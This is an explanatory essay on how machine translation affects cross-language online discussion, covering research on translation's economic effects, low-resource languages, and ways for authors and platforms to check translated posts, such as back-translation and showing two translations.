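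Some of the people who have lost work live in the same countries as the people the tools are supposed to help. The Financial Times notes that workers in poorer countries benefited from online piecework in the 2010s and are now exposed to AI. Someone like Ravi, with better English, might once have earned money translating for his neighbours, but they can now save that money by using the tools.

Llanos-Paredes and Frey also found that better machine translation reduced US employers' demand for Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French and German, the five foreign languages they examined. The finding concerns English speakers' reasons to learn other languages, and doesn't show that people elsewhere have less reason to learn English, which gives access to many more jobs and discussions.

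### Do the new voices tell English readers anything new?

A translated post can reach English readers without teaching them anything new. To show that a post did teach them something, a researcher would need evidence that the information was not already available in English and that readers did something better because of it. Sunita's report would meet both conditions if nobody on the forum had mentioned the old seal and members then fixed their controllers by replacing it. For viewpoints, a researcher could test whether readers can describe an unfamiliar position more accurately afterwards, even if they still disagree with it.

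The best evidence comes from finance. Fang and Lin (2023), in *Breaking the Language Barriers?*, studied US analysts who forecast the earnings of companies with foreign operations. Google Translate added languages at different times, so the researchers could compare forecasts made before and after analysts could translate, say, Polish news into English. They counted a company as affected once at least 10 percent of its subsidiaries were in countries whose main languages the service supported.

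Errors in analysts' average forecasts fell by 6.5 percent of a standard deviation. The improvement was small overall but larger for analysts who were unlikely to know the language (judged, crudely, by their ethnicity) and for those whose firms had nobody covering companies in the country concerned. The analysts also asked more questions about foreign suppliers, tariffs and local markets. In Fang and Lin (2025), a later version, analysts outside the US improved similarly. We would expect this pattern if translation gave people information they had lacked.

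The analysts were professional readers with a financial reason to search for foreign sources. Most forum members aren't looking for anything in Hindi, so they depend on someone else to bring it to them. The people who wrote the Polish news also didn't join the analysts' discussion. The case is good evidence that useful information exists outside English, but only weak evidence that conversation across languages will bring that information into English-language discussions.

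The tools can also add posts while removing what made them distinctive. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, AI suggestions made Indian and American writing more alike, so counting new authors may overstate the number of new viewpoints. Researchers could test this directly on forums by taking a random sample of translated posts and an equal number of posts by native speakers, then asking experts which ones contained something not already available in English. No such study seems to exist.

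### Will people still need English?

The OECD's *Bridging language barriers* (2023) explains that people who don't share a language can communicate if one of them learns the other's language or if a person or tool mediates. Machine translation makes mediation much cheaper, so people should need less English to follow a discussion. The eBay buyers searched in Spanish and bought from Americans, and readers in Brazil can read English-language Reddit threads in Portuguese. If automatic translation works well in both directions, someone may be able to spend years on an English-language forum without learning English.

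But the tools could also entrench English as the intermediary between other languages. YouTube, for example, dubs more languages into English than out of it, and offers no direct dubbing from Swahili into Hindi. Speakers of two smaller languages may find it easiest to communicate through English, whether their own or a machine's.

Author-side translation adds to the pull toward English. If Sunita posts only in English, another repairer who searches in Hindi won't find her advice, and there will be one more English page to train the next model on. With reader-side translation, her original stays online in Hindi and English speakers read a translation. Platforms and forum rules will therefore influence how central English remains. Meta's dubbing between Spanish and Portuguese shows that viewers don't always need an English version.

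Fewer people will probably need to know English, even as it keeps its central place in the software, but the change will be uneven across languages. Suppose fluent English would let someone take part in 100 discussions, and translation already lets a Japanese speaker take part in 80 of them and a Bhojpuri speaker in 30 (these numbers are also invented). Learning English would then add 20 discussions for the Japanese speaker and 70 for the Bhojpuri speaker. People whose languages the tools handle worst still have the most to gain from years of studying English, and they often have the fewest good schools.

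### Speakers of low-resource languages

Both causal studies found that translation helped most where the language barrier had been highest. This suggests that speakers of low-resource languages could gain the most if the tools worked for them. Fang and Lin found that analysts made more use of economic information from countries whose languages Google Translate covered, but not from other countries.

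Sunita's mother speaks Bhojpuri but doesn't know Hindi. Suppose a tool translates her account of the fault so badly that somebody needs two hours to repair the English, and the repaired version has a 5 percent chance of being read properly. If a proper reading is worth two hours to her, as it is to Sunita, her expected benefit is only six minutes, so she stays silent. Sunita, who can use Hindi, gets her report posted in 10 minutes. The tools have narrowed the gap between Sunita and English speakers but opened one between Sunita and her mother.

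*The 2020s Political Economy of Machine Translation* (2020) warned that machine translation could make the world economy more fractured and unequal. It estimated that halving the remaining language barrier between two markets would increase their trade by about 16 percent. If translation becomes good enough to do that for only some language pairs, everyone else falls further behind, even without losing anything they already have.

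Price is also an obstacle, though a smaller one than quality. The cheapest dubbing plan costs $6.99 a month, about 4 percent of India's average monthly income, which a Wikipedia editor put at $159. Companies also have less commercial reason to improve tools for people who can pay little and whom advertisers pay little to reach. Speakers of the smallest languages are therefore likely to depend on public money, volunteers or research projects for tools that Japanese speakers get from companies.

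## How can a translated contribution be made accurate and open to checking?

Sunita benefits from posting her fault report only if the translation is accurate, and she can't judge that by reading it. She can still catch many errors in other ways and make the rest easier for others to find.

### A procedure for someone with little English

1. Write short sentences in a language you know well. State who did what, and give dates such as "4 July" instead of "yesterday".
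2. Translate the text into English.
3. Translate the English back with a different system, without showing it the original.
4. Compare the two versions, starting with names, numbers and negations. Reword anything that has changed, and translate it again.
5. Post the original next to the English.
6. Say that a tool translated the post, and from which language.

The second system should differ from the first because systems trained on different data are less likely to make the same mistake. Sunita should check names, numbers and negations first, since a small error in one of them can do a lot of damage. Smooth wording matters less, although research cited in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025) suggests that clumsy wording lowers people's trust in a translation more than wrong meaning does. Some forums forbid foreign-language text or AI-written English, so she should read the rules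 before posting.

Suppose she writes the body of her post carefully but types the title in a hurry. The translations here are invented:

| Sunita's Hindi | First tool's English | Second tool's Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| *Kal ki baarish aur controller* (title) | Tomorrow's rain and the controller | *Kal ki baarish aur controller* |
| *Maine 6 controller khole.* | I opened 6 controllers. | *Maine 6 controller khole.* |
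| *5 mein purani seal ke peeche paani tha.* | In 5, there was water behind the old seal. | *5 mein purani seal ke peeche paani tha.* |
| *Board mat badlo.* | Replace the board. | *Board badlo.* |

The last line is missing *mat* ("don't"), and Sunita can see that without knowing any English. She rewords the sentence and tries again until *mat* appears in the last line.

The title is also wrong, even though its back-translation matches her Hindi exactly. She meant yesterday's rain, but *kal* can mean either "yesterday" or "tomorrow", so the mistaken "tomorrow" in the English becomes *kal* again when translated back. A matching back-translation therefore doesn't show that the English is correct, because wrong English can produce the same Hindi. Writing "4 July" in the title would have prevented the error.

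When Sunita refers to "the old seal", she means the earlier design, but an English reader may think she means a worn-out seal. Back-translation doesn't help here either, because *purani* has the same ambiguity. A part number or a photo would help.

### Does translating back help?

*Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) reports the best test of checking aids. In the study, 73 English speakers who knew little Spanish judged whether 20 Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance were safe to share, first unaided and then with one of four aids. Half of the translations were safe. Participants given back-translations judged 72 percent correctly, compared with 65 percent for those who saw suspected errors highlighted in the Spanish and 50 percent expected from guessing. Back-translation significantly improved on people's unaided judgments, but highlighting did not.

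A table of questions and answers did best, at 77 percent, though its lead over back-translation could be due to chance. An LLM wrote questions about the English text and answered them twice, once from the original and once from the back-translation, so participants could look for mismatches. Sunita could do something similar by giving a chatbot only the English and asking in Hindi, "Should I replace the board?"

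Even with help, people recognised good translations more reliably than bad ones. The researchers planted the errors in otherwise sound translations, and real errors may be harder to spot.

An earlier experiment, reported in *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* (Zouhar, Novák and colleagues, 2021), was less encouraging. In it, 52 English speakers wrote short messages, such as requests to a hotel, for translation into Czech or Estonian. Seeing a back-translation raised their confidence by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale but made no significant difference to the quality of the translations. Rewording sometimes helped. The Czech translation of "I teach my son English" used the word for an Englishman, and changing "English" to "English language" fixed it. In another message, replacing "has expired" with "is out of date" made the Czech worse.

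The two results are compatible because most of the translations in the 2021 experiment were already good, which left little to fix, while half of those in the 2025 experiment were unsafe. Back-translation is probably most useful when the tool makes serious errors fairly often, if the second system can handle the language. The 2021 participants took a median of 49 seconds per message, so checking a short post takes little time. The main risk is that writers become overconfident when the back-translation matches their original text.

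Authors may still overestimate how usable a translation is. In *OUVIA*, Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues (2026) had 174 people record requests in English, which software translated for Portuguese speakers. The senders rated how usable the translations were, then rated them again after learning how well the recipients had answered questions about them. Ratings fell in every group of senders, and most among Hindi speakers, from 3.76 to 3.35 out of 5. The share of questions answered correctly predicted the final ratings much better than standard quality scores did.

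Sunita could also check her post without software by asking readers at the end which part they would look at first. If someone answers "the board", she knows something has gone wrong.

### Labels and confidence marks

The simplest things a platform can provide are a label on translated text and one-tap access to the original. Readers who see the label are reminded that the author did not choose the translated words, but they can't tell from it which words are wrong. Bilingual readers can check the translation against the original, and anyone else can paste the original into another translator.

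Confidence marks would go further by telling readers which translations to doubt, but software has not been very good at identifying them. Martindale and Carpuat (2025), in *Improving MT-enabled Triage Performance with Multiple MT Outputs*, note that the best systems in a 2023 contest to locate translation errors scored below 0.3 out of 1. A system that found 30 percent of the real errors, and was right about 30 percent of the passages it flagged, would score 0.3. Sentence-level confidence scores are often unreliable too, and they don't tell the reader which part of the sentence to doubt.

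Highlighting did no better in the experiments with authors. Zouhar and colleagues found that it lowered people's confidence without improving their translations. But Ki and colleagues highlighted Spanish text that participants couldn't read. An English reader who sees a doubtful phrase highlighted in the English translation under a Hindi post could at least ask the author about it, so highlighting may work better for readers than for authors. Nobody seems to have tested it on a social platform.

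LLMs may make it possible to mark likely translation errors better, even for languages with little quality estimation software. In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, Metzger (2026) had three LLMs translate 15,493 passages into English from Pali, the language of an ancient Buddhist canon. Stronger LLMs then scored the translations without seeing a human version. On a sample of 3,000, checking the riskiest 10 percent would have caught 82 percent of the major errors. Other LLMs had decided what counted as a major error, with the help of a human translation. But the scores were also the most useful signal on 500 items that Metzger judged himself. Back-translation and disagreement between the three translators added little.

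That is promising for Bhojpuri, with two reservations. Judges no stronger than the translators did clearly worse, so a platform that already translates with its best model has no stronger model to check the translations. The Pali canon also has published English translations, which the judges may have seen in training, but Sunita's mother's account of a broken pump has none.

### Two translations at once

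Readers can look for errors themselves if the platform shows them two translations. Where the versions differ, at least one is probably doubtful.

Martindale and Carpuat asked 26 US intelligence analysts who knew little or no Persian to read translated comments from Iranian news sites and decide whether each was relevant to a topic, whom it was about and whether it was positive or negative. Some analysts saw one modern translation of each comment and others saw two. In half the tasks, they also saw a cruder version made largely from dictionaries.

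A second modern translation more than doubled the odds of judging relevance correctly. An analyst who would be right 75 percent of the time with one translation would be right about 87 percent of the time with two. The dictionary version helped analysts identify whom a comment was about. Showing all three versions helped less with judging relevance than showing only the two modern ones. No combination significantly improved judgments of whether a comment was positive or negative.

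That last result matters most for online argument, where readers need to know which side someone is on. Two translations would help a pump owner decide whether Sunita's post is about his controller, but might not help him tell whether she is being sarcastic. The study used pre-LLM systems, and the researchers deliberately included comments with misleading translations, so the gain on ordinary posts could be smaller.

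The method requires two systems that make different mistakes, but no quality estimation. Such a pair can be hard to find for smaller languages. If both systems confuse Bhojpuri words with Hindi ones, they will produce the same wrong answer.

### The Columbia proposal

*Improving social media for democratic discourse*, the October 2026 white paper from a Columbia University lab, proposes a "cross-lingual bridge layer" that combines several of these measures. The proposal is one page long, and the paper reports no test of it.

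Readers who switched the layer on would see the translation inline or beside the original, with a badge showing the model's confidence. They could suggest better wording, add cultural notes and pin terms to a small shared glossary. Live streams would have rolling subtitles, which other users or an LLM would tidy up.

The glossary is probably the most useful part for a technical forum. If one bilingual member records that *purani seal* means the earlier design, the software can apply that to every later post. It can do the same with the members' English nickname for the fault, which Sunita would not have guessed.

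Corrections by readers are riskier because they change the words that other people attribute to the author. The paper acknowledges that trolls could mistranslate posts on purpose, and suggests keeping a version history and having moderators step in. Notifying the author of each change and showing her a back-translation would also help. Finding people to make the corrections is the larger difficulty. Japanese posts would have plenty of bilingual readers, but Bhojpuri posts might have none, as happened on many small Wikipedia editions.

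Authors should also be able to switch translation off for a post or replace the platform's English with their own. The novelist Yuu Kamiya might have corrected X's translation of his words instead of complaining about it. Sunita could ask Ravi to supply the English. But an author could attach polite English to a hateful post in another language, so the platform should label the author's version and let readers see a machine translation with one tap. Even if an author switches translation off, any reader can still copy a public post into a translator.

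### Checking during a conversation

People in a live discussion don't have time for a six-step procedure. LINC is a meeting tool that shows a running transcript next to its translation and lets people press a button to speak in their own language. Gautam and Jasim (*LINC*, 2025) designed it after surveying 64 researchers who speak English as a second language, a third of whom said they had trouble expressing themselves in meetings.

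Eighteen people tried it in six groups of three, each with one native English speaker and two second-language speakers. The groups met in person for about 24 minutes to discuss a topic they had chosen. Nine participants said they could take part more than in earlier meetings, four of them significantly more. A third said they had understood everything clearly, and another 44 percent said they had understood most things. Some participants used the transcript to check an unclear term before asking about it. Forum readers can do similar checking when one tap shows them the original text.

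Participants also found it hard to read and listen at the same time. Mistranslations sometimes stopped the discussion while someone asked what a sentence meant, though they could at least ask immediately. The study relied on participants' own impressions and had no comparison group that met without the tool, and most participants rated their English as good or very good. It therefore gives some reason to show originals and translations together, but little evidence of how someone like Sunita would manage.

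### Who does the work?

| Measure | Who does the work | Main cost | Value where quality estimation is poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short sentences and dates | Author | A few minutes | High, in any language |
| Back-translation | Author | About a minute for a short post | Depends on both systems |
| Label and original | Platform or author | Screen space, and some readers' trust | Good if someone can read the original |
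| Confidence marks | Platform | Computing for every post | Low, unless a stronger LLM can judge |
| Two translations | Platform and reader | A second translation and more reading | Good if the systems make different mistakes |
| Corrections and glossaries | Bilingual readers | Volunteers' time | High per correction, but few people to make them |
| Author's off switch | Author | Lost readers | The same in any language |

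Authors have to carry out most of the methods that work in every language, though they often have the least time and the least English. Platforms could do some of this work. For example, before Sunita posts, the software could ask her in Hindi whether she means yesterday or tomorrow by *kal*.

### What speakers of Indigenous languages ask for

An author can consent to the translation of one post, but building a translation system for a small language affects everyone who speaks it. Most of the 22 people Mager and colleagues surveyed thought such a system would benefit their language. Seventy-seven percent said their community did not restrict sharing the language with outsiders, and the conditions respondents set were mainly about control.

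Respondents wanted members of the community involved in the research, partly because only speakers know how people use the language. They disagreed about who should own the data. About 29 percent of answers favoured the community, 21 percent the speakers who contributed, and 17 percent the outside researchers. Many wanted the data to be public, and one described being unable to access recordings of their own people held by academics and libraries. Mager and colleagues therefore recommend agreeing on ownership before work begins, with separate financial terms for any commercial use.

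Some respondents wanted to keep ceremonies and sacred songs out of machine translation. Others valued their language because outsiders can't follow it, which keeps family conversations and community meetings private. Translation would remove that privacy even for people who never use the tool. It is hard to say who could consent on their behalf, because some communities have no central authority, and one respondent argued that nobody has the right to restrict a language's spread.

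Respondents were almost evenly divided on whether developers should release an experimental system. Supporters thought people could improve it over time, while opponents feared that learners would pick up its mistakes. A clear label would partly address that fear, but wouldn't stop bad translations from spreading as text.

Mager and colleagues also advise developers not to train on the Bible without consulting the community, because missionaries used translation to change Indigenous cultures. This could delay tools by years for languages with no other translated text. But respondents most wanted machines to translate everyday conversation, and developers who collected everyday speech with a community's agreement would get better material for translating forum posts.
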